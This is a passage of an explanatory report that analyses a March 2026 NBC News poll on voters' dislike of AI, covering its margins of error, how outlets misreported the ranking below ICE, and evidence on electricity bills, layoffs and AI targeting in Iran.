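# How news outlets explained the public's dislike of AI after the March 2026 NBC News poll

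## What the NBC News poll asked and found

For the March 2026 NBC News poll, the polling firms Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies interviewed 1,000 registered voters nationwide between February 27 and March 3. They asked how voters felt about politics, the economy and a list of public figures and institutions, which also included artificial intelligence. Of the voters interviewed, 26% felt positively about AI and 46% felt negatively, making it slightly less popular than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations.

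Newspapers, magazines and websites wrote about that result for the rest of the month, and most of them offered explanations for it. These included electricity bills, layoffs, the use of AI to pick bombing targets in Iran, and an industry that had earned people's distrust. None of these explanations came from voters' answers to the poll. The four AI questions that the pollsters released did not include one about why people felt as they did.

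### Who the pollsters interviewed

The news site Latin Times identifies Jeff Horwitt of Hart Research as a Democratic pollster and Bill McInturff of Public Opinion Strategies as a Republican one. Having pollsters from both parties work on the survey makes it harder to attribute a result to one party's wording of the questions.

Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies' *NBC News Survey* (2026), the pollsters' topline, gives the exact wording of each question and the overall results. The firms reached 620 people by cellphone and 309 through an online survey sent by text message; the other 71 were presumably on landlines. Democrats and Republicans each made up 42% of the sample, including leaners, who first call themselves independent but say they feel closer to one party when pressed. Another 12% were strictly independent. About a quarter of the sample was under 35.

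The NBC poll left out adults who are not registered to vote. When the same firms surveyed adults in general for the business channel CNBC, in Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies' *CNBC All America Economic Survey Q3* (2025), 19% said they were not registered. So a headline about what "Americans" think of AI applies the NBC result a little too broadly.

A war also started during the interview period. The pollsters added questions about Iran on February 28 and asked them of 753 people. The other 247 had given their views on AI the day before.

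A sample of 1,000 will rarely match the whole electorate exactly. The margin of error is the range within which the sample's result is likely to lie from the true figure, because only some people answered. The pollsters put it at 3.1 points. That is the usual calculation, at 95% confidence, for a percentage near 50:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The 46% who felt negatively therefore represent somewhere between 43% and 49% of registered voters. The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. The firms gave a margin of 4.38 points for half-samples of 500 in the CNBC survey, and the same formula gives 6.2 points for the 250 or so voters under 35 in the NBC poll. These larger margins apply when comparing young voters with old ones, or Democrats with Republicans. The formula covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by people hanging up on pollsters or by wording that nudges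 people toward an answer.

### The four questions about AI

The AI rating that made the headlines came from a question early in the interview. The pollsters gave people fourteen names in random order and asked them to rate their feelings toward each on a five-point scale. Six of the names were politicians, and the others included the two parties, Pope Leo XIV, the comedian Stephen Colbert, ICE and Iran. AI was the only technology. Five percent of voters felt very positive about AI, 21% somewhat positive, 27% neutral, 24% somewhat negative and 22% very negative. The last 1% were not sure or did not know the name.

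Pollsters often reduce such a scale to net favorability, the percentage who view something positively minus the percentage who view it negatively. For AI that is 26 minus 46, or -20. The number is useful for ranking things, but it leaves out neutral voters, who slightly outnumber those with a positive view of AI, and it counts mild dislike the same as loathing. Headline writers used "hate" and "despise", while 22% of voters chose the most negative answer available.

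Net favorability also has a larger margin of error than either percentage alone, because a sample with too many critics will tend to have too few admirers, and the two errors add up. For shares p and q of the same n people, the margin is

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

which comes to about 5 points for AI. The true rating among registered voters could plausibly be anything from -25 to -15. It is negative either way, though a gap of two points from a neighbor in the ranking, such as ICE, means very little.

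Much later in the interview, the pollsters returned to AI and asked people to choose between two statements, whose order they rotated. Of those asked, 34% chose the statement that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 57% chose the one that the risks outweigh the benefits. The pollsters offered no middle option this time, although 2% volunteered "a little of both" and 7% were not sure.

The lack of a neutral option probably accounts for some of the gap between 57% here and 46% on the feelings scale, since people who had called themselves neutral now had to choose a side. At least 11% of voters must have judged the risks greater without having rated AI negatively. Those answers are consistent, because people can like something, such as motorcycles, even if they think its risks outweigh its benefits. The statements also mention no particular risk, so the 57% may include voters who were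 thinking of a layoff, a power bill, or a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice.

The pollsters also asked which party would do a better job on each of eight issues. On "dealing with artificial intelligence", 19% chose the Democrats and 20% the Republicans, while 24% thought both about the same, 33% thought neither would do a good job, and 4% were not sure. The next-highest figure for "neither" on any issue was 17%, on healthcare. On the economy, each party got 40%, more than the two got together on AI. Voters who answered "neither" on AI may be unhappy with what both parties have done about it, or they may not know what either party proposes.

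For the remaining AI item, the pollsters asked whether people had used an AI platform in the past two or three months, and named ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples. Fifty-six percent of voters said they had, and 44% said they had not. The topline gives earlier figures only for this AI item, with 53% saying they had in August 2025 and 48% in December 2025. Both figures come from CNBC surveys and, according to the topline's key, cover all adults, while the March figure covers registered voters.

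Some of the rise since December is probably real, even though the December figure of 48% covers all adults and the March figure of 56% covers only registered voters. If use had not changed since December, and about 80% of adults are registered, as in the October CNBC survey, then only about 16% of unregistered adults could be users, which seems too low. But measured from August, the rise is three points, which is within the sampling error of two polls of this size.

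The public can use AI and worry about it without much contradiction. In the poll, 56% of voters used AI and 57% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, so as few as 13% could be in both groups. The true overlap is surely larger, but the topline results don't break down users' opinions.

### No question about reasons

Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies released no question that asked people to say in their own words why they dislike AI, and none that asked how much each of a list of possible harms from AI worries them. Either kind of question could have helped explain the dislike. The firms held back question 27 for later release, but it probably wasn't about AI, because it came just before interviewers introduced the topic.

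The rest of the questionnaire does not supply the missing information. The pollsters asked for the most important issue facing the country and offered nine choices. AI was not among them, so a voter who cared most about it would have had to volunteer it, and only 1% volunteered any other issue. Inflation and the cost of living tied for first place at 26%. Some of those voters may well have been thinking of electricity bills, but nothing connects their answer to AI.

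Results for particular groups of voters do not explain why people dislike AI either. The Washington Times (2026), for example, reported a wide gap between younger and older voters. That gap rules out some accounts of who dislikes AI, but young people could be hostile because they fear for their first jobs, because they see more AI-generated junk online, or for some reason nobody has thought to ask about.

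The outlets' explanations may still be right. Electricity bills, for example, may have turned people against AI. But the evidence has to come from outside this poll, preferably from surveys that asked directly about bills, jobs or weapons.

### One reading of feelings

The topline includes long series of earlier results for many of the names on the list, going back to July 1990 for Donald Trump and April 2018 for ICE. For AI, it has only the March 2026 result. It also has no earlier AI results for the questions about risks and about the parties.

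The poll therefore cannot show that dislike of AI was growing, which is what the press meant by "AI backlash". *People Really, Really Despise AI*, Tangermann's article for the technology news site Futurism, began by stating that anti-AI sentiment had "surged over the last year" and then presented the NBC figures. Those figures don't rule out a rating of -30 for AI a year earlier.

Even so, Tangermann was probably right about the direction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 30, includes a repeated question, which the NBC topline lacks. It found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026). A change that large is hard to attribute to sampling error. However, the question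 measures expected harm, which can rise without people's feelings about AI changing by the same amount.

In September 2026, NBC's Decision Desk surveyed more than 7,000 adults, and 70% said they were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). That figure can't be compared with the 46% from March to show a rise, because the September poll asked a different question, offered different answer choices, and surveyed a different group, adults in general.

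### The coverage

The articles about the March poll came from quite different corners of the press:

- March 9: Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, covered the result for Fortune, a business magazine. He brought in predictions about jobs, higher utility bills and local opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that train or run AI systems and draw large amounts of electricity.
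- By March 12: Tangermann wrote for Futurism on the day that the AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon. His opening paragraph names electricity bills, layoffs and the bombing of Iran.
- March 12: The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, ran a news report that dwells on uncertainty about jobs. Its reporter wrote that voters had weighed AI's benefits against its "cost", where the pollsters' word was "risks". The swap matters a little, because a cost sounds like something people are already paying.
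- By March 14: TheBlaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* is an opinion column by Donald Kendal for a conservative outlet. He declined to pick a single cause and described "a perfect storm of distrust".
- March 31: YourTango's *Survey Reveals The One Thing Most Americans Actually Agree Is The Absolute Worst* took the poll to the readers of a lifestyle site. "Most" is too strong for a negative rating of 46%.

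Two further articles are undated. *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*, from Gizmodo, another technology news site, lists the most grievances, including white-collar unemployment, chatbots that encourage self-harm, surveillance, and water shortages near data centers. It also reported that a majority of voters thought neither party was dealing adequately with AI, but only 33% of voters said this in the poll. The share exceeds half only if it includes the 24% who rated the parties about the same.

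*Public Sentiment Sours as AI Faces Unpopularity Crisis* (2026), on the trade site Techstrong.ai, lists much the same grievances as Gizmodo's article and likewise reports that AI use grew from 48% in December to 56% in March. Neither article mentions the August figure of 53%.

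## The ranking below ICE and how it was retold

Most headlines about the poll came from one table. Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies ranked the fourteen names by net favorability, and AI came twelfth, just below ICE. Gizmodo's headline was "People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE".

The full ranking is below, in percentages of registered voters. The negative totals include the "very negative" figures, which come from the detailed results.

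| Name | Positive | Negative | Very negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | 42 | 8 | 4 | +34 |
| Stephen Colbert | 35 | 25 | 19 | +10 |
| Marco Rubio | 34 | 41 | 26 | -7 |
| Sanctuary cities | 33 | 43 | 36 | -10 |
| JD Vance | 38 | 49 | 41 | -11 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 31 | 42 | 33 | -11 |
| Donald Trump | 41 | 53 | 47 | -12 |
| The Republican Party | 37 | 51 | 36 | -14 |
| Kamala Harris | 34 | 51 | 40 | -17 |
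| Gavin Newsom | 27 | 45 | 36 | -18 |
| ICE | 38 | 56 | 47 | -18 |
| AI | 26 | 46 | 22 | -20 |
| The Democratic Party | 30 | 52 | 35 | -22 |
| Iran | 8 | 61 | 40 | -53 |

Sanctuary cities limit their cooperation with federal immigration agents. Only half the sample rated Colbert, so his figures are less precise than most of the others.

### More critics for ICE, fewer fans for AI

Gizmodo's headline is wrong if hating something means having a negative view of it, because more voters felt negatively about ICE (56%) than about AI (46%). AI had the eighth-highest negative rating of the fourteen subjects, behind Iran, ICE, Trump, both parties, Harris and Vance.

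AI's net rating, its positive share minus its negative share, was lower than ICE's because just 26% of respondents viewed AI positively, compared with 38% for ICE. Only Iran had a lower positive share.

ICE may rank above AI because it has kept its supporters, many of whom presumably favor more deportations. Its positive share has stayed between 37% and 39% in all four of the pollsters' listed readings since July 2018, while its negative share rose from 37% to 56% and its neutral share fell from 21% to 6%. AI doesn't seem to have a comparable bloc of loyal supporters, and 27% of voters were still neutral about it.

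"Hate" is also a strong word for what most of AI's critics reported. 22% of voters were very negative about AI, compared with 47% for ICE, and only Pope Leo and Colbert drew fewer very negative answers. AI had the largest "somewhat negative" share on the list, at 24%. About half of AI's critics therefore chose the milder answer, compared with fewer than one in five of ICE's.

Counting strong feelings more heavily is enough to reverse the order. Suppose a "very" answer counts for two points, a "somewhat" answer for one and a neutral answer for nothing. Per hundred voters, the scores are then:

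AI: (2 × 5) + 21 − 24 − (2 × 22) = −37

ICE: (2 × 26) + 12 − 9 − (2 × 47) = −39

The choice of two points is arbitrary, but so is giving both answers the same weight, as net favorability does.

The headline has some support, since 64% of voters who took a side were negative about AI and 60% were negative about ICE. But that difference is about the size of the sampling error. A safer headline would have been that fewer voters had a positive view of AI than of ICE, because that gap is 12 points, far too large to be due to chance.

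### How much a two-point gap can show

Even on net favorability, the poll can't establish that AI is less popular than ICE. The margin of error on AI's net rating is about 5.1 points. For ICE, the same formula gives

1.96 × √((0.38 + 0.56 − 0.18²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points. ICE's margin is larger because fewer voters were neutral about it.

The error on the gap between them depends on how the two opinions go together. If knowing what someone thinks of ICE gives no clue to what they think of AI, the margins combine like this:

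√(5.1² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.8

AI's true rating could then be almost 10 points below ICE's or almost 6 points above it.

Opinions of AI and ICE probably go together to some extent. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. ICE surely divides the parties in the same direction. A sample with slightly too many Republicans would therefore raise both ratings, and subtracting one from the other would cancel part of the error, bringing the margin of error below 7.8 points. The topline doesn't show how individual voters answered both questions, so the exact figure is unknown.

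The margin of error on the gap can't fall far enough to make the ranking reliable, however. It would be smallest if opinions of AI and ICE lined up as closely as the published percentages allow, with everyone who dislikes AI also disliking ICE and everyone who likes AI also liking ICE. Even then, about 100 of the 1,000 voters would have to be neutral on AI and negative on ICE, and about 120 neutral on AI and positive on ICE. The two-point gap is the difference between these two groups, and a fair coin tossed 220 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The margin of error would still be 2.9 points, which is larger than the gap.

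The real margins are probably wider than these. Pollsters usually weight their results, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate, and this adds error. Hart Research and Public Opinion Strategies reported a margin of 3.1 points, which is what the simple formula gives without allowing for weighting. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) also had a final sample of 1,000 people, but reported 3.84 points after adjusting for weighting and survey design. The same adjustment would turn 7.8 points into about 9.7.

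AI is clearly more popular than Iran and less popular than the Pope. Its 8-point gap with Trump is about as large as the sampling error, and its gaps with the Republican Party, Harris, Newsom, ICE and the Democratic Party are too small to rank it above or below any of them. Angelo correctly reported every net rating he used, but his Fortune headline, which said people hate AI less than they hate Democrats, also relies on a two-point difference.

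Ratings for AI also vary with the question asked. In the Fox News poll, 43% of voters were favorable and 54% unfavorable, for a net of -11, and almost everyone chose one or the other. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put the net at -9 in September and +1 in early October. Some of the difference from the NBC result may reflect real change since March, but some must come from the questions, because the NBC scale offered a neutral answer and more than a quarter of people chose it.

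ICE's rating varies between polls too. PRRI's *Survey* (2026), published in late March, found that 33% of Americans had a favorable view of ICE officers, five points below the agency's positive rating in the NBC poll. Comparing AI's rating from one pollster with ICE's from another is not a reliable way to rank them, because the wording and the samples differ.

### The same table as a story about Democrats

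The table lists 14 names, so a reporter can compare 91 different pairs, each by positive share, negative share or net rating. Several outlets used the table to write about something other than AI.

Mediaite's *Wild New Poll Finds That Trump Is More Popular Than Newsom* is mainly about Trump's lead over Newsom and Harris, two possible Democratic candidates for president. It mentions AI once, in a sentence about how badly the Democratic Party polled. In that sentence, Iran's negative share is misprinted as 51% instead of 61%.

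The Western Journal's *NBC News Poll* (2026) doesn't mention AI. The conservative outlet compared the shares of people with positive views and reported that ICE was "beating out the Democrats by eight points", 38% to 30%. It presented ICE as doing rather well, while Gizmodo used the same result to present ICE as an example of something unpopular and AI's worse rating as humiliating.

*Gavin Newsom And Democrats Hit Remarkable New Low*, from the sports and opinion site OutKick, focused on California's governor. It ranked the names by positive share, which put Newsom third from the bottom, one point above AI. That method puts people who aren't well known at a disadvantage. Thirteen percent of voters either didn't know Newsom's name or weren't sure how they felt about him, so they couldn't add to his positive share. A few lines later, OutKick also used net ratings to show that ICE was ahead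 of the Democratic Party. Newsom trailed ICE on positive share, but their net ratings were tied at -18.

The Washington Examiner's *ICE is more popular than Democrats, NBC poll shows* (2026) also left AI out. It put Trump's positive share at 42%, one point too high. More importantly, it opened by claiming that the public viewed the Democratic Party "more negatively than the very institutions the party frequently attacks", with ICE as its main example, but more voters felt negatively about ICE (56%) than about the party (52%).

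Futurism's *You're Gonna Be Unpopular* made the same mistake from the other side of politics. It called ICE's deportation program brutal and wrote that AI was "viewed even more negatively" than the agency, then gave the correct net ratings. Both outlets took AI's lower net rating to mean that it had more critics than ICE, but ICE had more.

Choosing AI as the subject was an ordinary editorial decision, and a technology site has good reason to write about it. But the ranking didn't require that choice, since the Democratic Party ranked even lower and Newsom was close by. Outlets that chose AI then had to explain why people dislike it, which the table didn't show.

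### From risks to a verdict on humanity

Outlets changed other results besides the ranking when they retold them. The Washington Times replaced the "risks" of AI with "costs". WCBM's *Americans have little confidence in lawmakers managing AI policy* described the 57% who thought the risks outweigh the benefits as a majority who expect AI to be "a net negative for humanity".

WCBM, a Baltimore radio station, probably got the poll from the Washington Times. Both articles compare 12,700 jobs lost to AI with the number of jobs data centers have created, figures unrelated to the poll. The Washington Times reported 119,900 jobs created, and WCBM printed "119,00", which looks like the same number with a digit missing.

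The same person might answer the three versions differently. A voter who thinks AI will most likely turn out well could still believe that better search results don't justify a small chance of disaster. That voter would say the risks outweigh the benefits without expecting AI to be bad for humanity. Another voter might have been thinking only of their own job. WCBM's version describes all of these voters as expecting AI to be bad for humanity.

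### Where Trump's -19 came from

Gizmodo reported that voters also preferred Trump to AI, and gave his "current net approval rating" as -19. That figure doesn't match the NBC poll, in which his net favorability was -12 and his net job approval was -10 (44% approved and 54% disapproved).

The most likely source is The Economist. Soon after the strikes on Iran began, The Daily Beast reported that the magazine's tracker had Trump's net approval at -19. The source could also be an earlier poll for the magazine, in which YouGov (2026) found 37% approving and 56% disapproving between February 6 and 9, which is also -19. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll from the week when coverage of the NBC results began doesn't fit, because it found 40% approving and 55% disapproving, or -15.

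So Gizmodo's number may have been a correct YouGov figure for Trump's job approval among adult citizens, whereas the NBC table measured registered voters' feelings. In a sentence about the NBC ranking, most readers would take it for Trump's score in that ranking. The mix-up made AI look better by comparison. With Trump at -19, AI trails him by one point, but in the NBC table it trails him by eight.

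### Harms that voters never "cited"

The trade-site article that listed much the same grievances as Gizmodo's also puts Trump at -19, again without a source, and repeats Gizmodo's mistake about how many voters found neither party adequate on AI. These shared mistakes suggest that one article may have drawn on the other. Neither has a date, but the trade site's reads like a condensed version of Gizmodo's, with the same harms in nearly the same order.

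The trade site's condensed version made a more serious error by attributing to voters a list of complaints about AI that Gizmodo's reporter had compiled from other news. The reporter had been fairly clear about whose complaints they were. Experts warned of mass unemployment among white-collar workers, bereaved families were suing chatbot companies, and people living near data centers complained about water and bills. The trade site wrote that "voters cited a litany of concrete harm" and then gave much the same list.

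Voters did not cite such reasons, because the released questions gave them no opportunity to. The trade site also described a "sharp decline in sentiment", although the pollsters had measured feelings about AI only once. A reader who learned about the poll there would think it had measured why voters disliked AI and how much that dislike had grown.

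## Futurism: electricity bills, layoffs and targeting in Iran

In his Futurism article, Tangermann gave three reasons for disliking AI before he mentioned the poll. He wrote that the industry's obsession with AI had "driven up electricity bills, been used to justify mass layoffs", and helped the US military decide where to bomb Iran.

Further down, he gave other reasons for the dislike: AI had become hard to avoid in everyday life, companies were making employees use it against their will, and people near data centers had to live with the noise of gas turbines. The turbines generate electricity, often because the local grid can't supply enough, though he wrote that they cool the AI chips.

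Tangermann was surer of some of these causes than of others. He stated as fact that AI had raised electricity bills, but in his last paragraph he wrote that energy bills were "allegedly skyrocketing". He may have hedged the second claim because it is stronger and seems to concern people living near data centers. He also wrote that it was unclear how much the bombing of Iran had mattered to the people who answered the poll. It is also unclear how much bills and layoffs mattered to them.

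### How data centers raise electricity bills

A data center can raise other people's bills in two main ways, the slower of which is through construction. A utility that builds a power plant or transmission line recovers the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over decades, and regulators decide how much households, factories and data centers each pay. A data center that pays its full share can lower other bills, because the utility spreads its fixed costs over more electricity. But if the data center pays too little, or never opens after the utility has built a line for it, other customers cover the rest.

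Data centers can raise electricity bills faster through a capacity market, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia, buys this capacity at auctions based on forecast demand. Plants that win generally get the same price, so when forecast demand rises faster than supply, customers pay more for all the capacity, including what they already needed. Planned data centers can therefore raise electricity prices before they are built.

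PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold in one auction, from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year ending in May 2025 to $269.92 for the year after, according to State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The next three auctions produced prices of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00, which would have been higher without temporary price caps. The state's investigators blamed growing demand and a lack of new supply, and noted that uncertainty about how many data centers will be built also discourages investors in power plants.

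Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions together. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) reports that the monitor put the data center cost of the two auctions before July's at $13.8 billion. That leaves about $9.3 billion for the auction that set the price customers were paying at the time of the NBC poll, which applied from June 2025 to May 2026.

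Take a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and draws 2 kilowatts, or 0.002 megawatts, when demand on the grid peaks. If its utility passes on the whole capacity cost, the household's monthly share before June 2025 was

0.002 × $28.92 × 30 ≈ $1.74

and from June 2025 it was

0.002 × $269.92 × 30 ≈ $16.20

or about $14.50 more. Data centers probably account for more than half of that increase. Utility Dive (2026), a trade news site, reported the monitor's estimate that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price in 2026 through July, all of it in capacity costs. For 900 kilowatt-hours, that comes to about $9.40 a month.

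The increase from other causes was much larger. PJM's total wholesale cost averaged $136.53 per megawatt-hour in the first three months of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier, and the monitor's $10.48 is less than a fifth of that difference. The two periods don't match exactly, and the $10.48 leaves out anything data centers added to the price of transmission or of electricity itself. Even so, data centers would have to have added more than five times the monitor's figure to account for the whole 76% increase, which Energy Connects' headline attributes to the AI buildout.

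Fuel is one of those other causes. MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reported that PJM's average energy price rose by 50.4% in 2025, with fuel and other consumables as the largest share. Household bills also include the cost of local wires, storm repairs and taxes, none of which has much to do with AI. The monitor counts data centers of every kind, including those that stream films and store photos.

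Households pay for the data centers' share because PJM spreads capacity costs widely. "This is a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint," the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Industrial Info Resources. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) noted that the effect on a particular bill depends on the state, the utility and the customer. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that they pay for it themselves. A political agreement described by the consultancy Charles River Associates partly meets that goal. It directs PJM to buy new capacity for data centers and to charge their utilities for it first.

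### Whether voters blamed AI for their bills

Tangermann was right that AI had raised some people's bills, at least in PJM's region. The higher capacity price had been in effect there for about nine months when the pollsters called. An ordinary electricity bill has no line for data centers, so most people would have needed the news to make the connection. In January, for example, Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for 40% of the cost of PJM's December auction. Nearly all of that was for data centers not yet built.

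Some people already linked AI to electricity bills and job loss before the NBC poll. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reported a Politico poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job loss. Offering two electricity problems may have made people more likely to choose one, but the answers show that many people were concerned about bills in February.

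In the same poll, 37% supported a new data center in their area, and support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill. The PJM household above was paying almost twice that much for data centers, most of them far from its home. But the Politico pollsters were asking about data centers, and a person can oppose having one nearby and still like using a chatbot.

A better test would compare AI's rating inside and outside PJM's region. If bills were a major cause of the dislike, AI should be less popular where data centers have raised bills most. The NBC topline has only national results, so it can't be used for this comparison.

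### Layoffs, AI at work and noise

Tangermann was careful to write that companies had used AI to justify layoffs, which is true even if they would have cut the same jobs anyway. Voters had reason to worry by then, and 63% of respondents in a February Economist/YouGov poll that Draeger cites expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. It is harder to show that this worry lowered AI's rating.

He offered no figures for his claim that employees have to use AI against their will. This surely happens, but it can't directly explain the views of people without an employer. In the Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies poll, 36% of voters weren't working, mostly because they had retired. Those people may have encountered unwanted AI elsewhere, such as in customer service.

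Tangermann also called AI "practically inescapable", but many people don't experience it that way. In the Quinnipiac University Poll later in March, 21% said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot, while 47% said it affected them only a little or not at all. People can use AI without noticing it, such as when a bank screens their payments. But these figures had barely changed since April 2025, even though many more people now expected AI to harm them. So a growing sense that AI is everywhere probably doesn't explain the increase in pessimism.

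Noise is a problem for people who live beside gas turbines, but too few voters live that close for it to explain much of a national result. Quinnipiac found that even among people who opposed a local data center, fewer objected to noise than to electricity costs or water use.

### What AI did in the bombing of Iran

Anonymous sources told several major news organizations that the US military had used AI in its attack on Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, in *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Its sources said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulating battles. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported that two sources had also confirmed the use of Claude, but the Pentagon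 had not explained exactly what it was for.

Claude works inside a larger program, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir makes for the military. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the think tank CSIS explains that image-recognition models pick out possible targets in satellite and drone footage and mark them with yellow boxes. A person checks the labels, selects a target, compares the planes or missiles that could reach it, and orders the strike, all on the same screen. According to CSIS, Maven helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have hit before.

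Claude probably played a smaller part in this than some headlines implied. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that makes the rest of Maven easier to use and says it doesn't recommend targets directly. A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said Claude mainly sifts through intelligence reports and people still run the targeting process. CBS could not verify whether the military used Claude in the February 28 strike on a girls' school in Iran, which Defense One says killed 175 people.

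Tangermann's opening claim that AI helped the military decide where to drop bombs therefore holds up. His later statement that the Defense Department was using AI "to select targets" goes further, because military policy leaves the selection to people. That distinction matters less if people approve targets very quickly. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them, and assess whether hitting them was legal.

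In a related dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In August a federal court in California found one of the designations to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation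 Upheld* (November 2026). The dispute could have made AI either more or less popular, since some voters may have been reassured that an AI company was willing to refuse the Pentagon.

### What voters could have known about Iran

About a quarter of the voters had answered before the strikes began, so AI's role in the war can't have influenced them. The other 753 answered between February 28 and March 3, and some of them couldn't have read about AI's role either.

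The Journal's story appeared late on the first day of the war or early on the second. Firstpost's *US military used Claude AI in Iran strikes* (2026) had summarized it by 12:52 p.m. in India on March 1, the middle of the night in New York. So most people interviewed on February 28 probably hadn't seen it. The public radio station WBUR (2026) discussed the subject on air on March 2. On the afternoon of March 3, the last day of interviewing, Angelo's *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026) quoted an academic who said AI was recommending targets faster than "the speed of thought".

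Much of the coverage of AI's role in the Iran campaign came too late to influence the poll. On March 4, The National (2026) cited a Washington Post account of Claude's role. On March 6, The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) repeated the Post's report that Maven had helped the US strike 1,000 targets in a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly confirmed on March 11 that his forces were using AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He didn't name the systems, and he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

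In April, Marquette University found that 76% of Americans had heard a lot about the war, but they may not have heard that AI helped choose the targets. In the war's first days, the Pentagon's software was a minor part of the news compared with the missile attacks and the death of Iran's leader.

The NBC poll's questions wouldn't have prompted people to connect AI with the war in Iran. Interviewers asked about Trump's handling of Iran shortly before asking about feelings toward AI, but they didn't mention AI's use in the war. They asked about the military action itself after both questions on what people thought of AI.

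The war would have needed an enormous effect to account for the whole result. Suppose that voters would otherwise have been evenly split on AI, for a net rating of zero. Since only 753 of the 1,000 answered after the strikes began, AI's net rating among them would have had to fall by

20 / 0.753 ≈ 27 points

in four days. A small effect is quite possible, though. If the news raised the negative share by four points among those 753 voters, it would have raised the overall figure by three, say from 43% to 46%.

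The pollsters could look for such an effect by comparing the answers from February 27 with the later ones. But the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so they couldn't distinguish a four-point change from sampling error. The people who answer on the first day of a survey may also differ from those who take longer to reach.

Later surveys are mixed on whether AI targeting bothers people. A Quinnipiac University Poll conducted on March 19–23 found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Gen Z opposed it by 69% to 24%. In May, the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies described the use of AI in Iran to people and asked for their reactions in their own words. More of them expressed support than any other view (*Focus Poll*, 2026). The description mentioned that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets, so people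 may have been responding to apparent military success. Neither survey connects opinions about targeting to feelings about AI in general.

### Dislike of AI before the war

Polls from the weeks before the strikes already showed a good deal of unease about AI. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was about right and 6% said it was too slow. Only 36% were confident the federal government could regulate it properly, about the same as the 39% in 2023.

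In *To AI or Not To AI?*, Bevan (2026) reported a late-January Ipsos poll in which 63% of adults said products and services using AI made them nervous. The same share expected to use AI more in the future. In his Fortune article about the NBC poll, Angelo mentioned a February survey by the research firm Verasight in which 56% of respondents were anxious about the rise of AI.

None of these questions measures dislike exactly, since a voter who likes AI might still want it to slow down. The February Economist/YouGov poll comes closer because respondents gave an overall judgment, though only about AI's effect on the US economy. 45% expected that effect to be negative, 17% expected it to be positive, and 24% expected it to be equally positive and negative.

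The pessimism also predates that winter. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 38% expected more good. The war began about three weeks before Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, so it could explain some of the rise in pessimism between the two surveys. But pessimists already outnumbered optimists ten months before the first strike, so the bombing of Iran can at most have added to an existing dislike.

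## The pollsters' explanation: fear for jobs

NBC's report on the poll, by Allan Smith, tied the dislike of AI mainly to fear for jobs. Much of its reasoning came from Micah Roberts of Public Opinion Strategies, the Republican firm on the polling team. The pollsters had not asked voters why they disliked AI, so Roberts based his argument on which groups disliked it most, using results that the topline leaves out.

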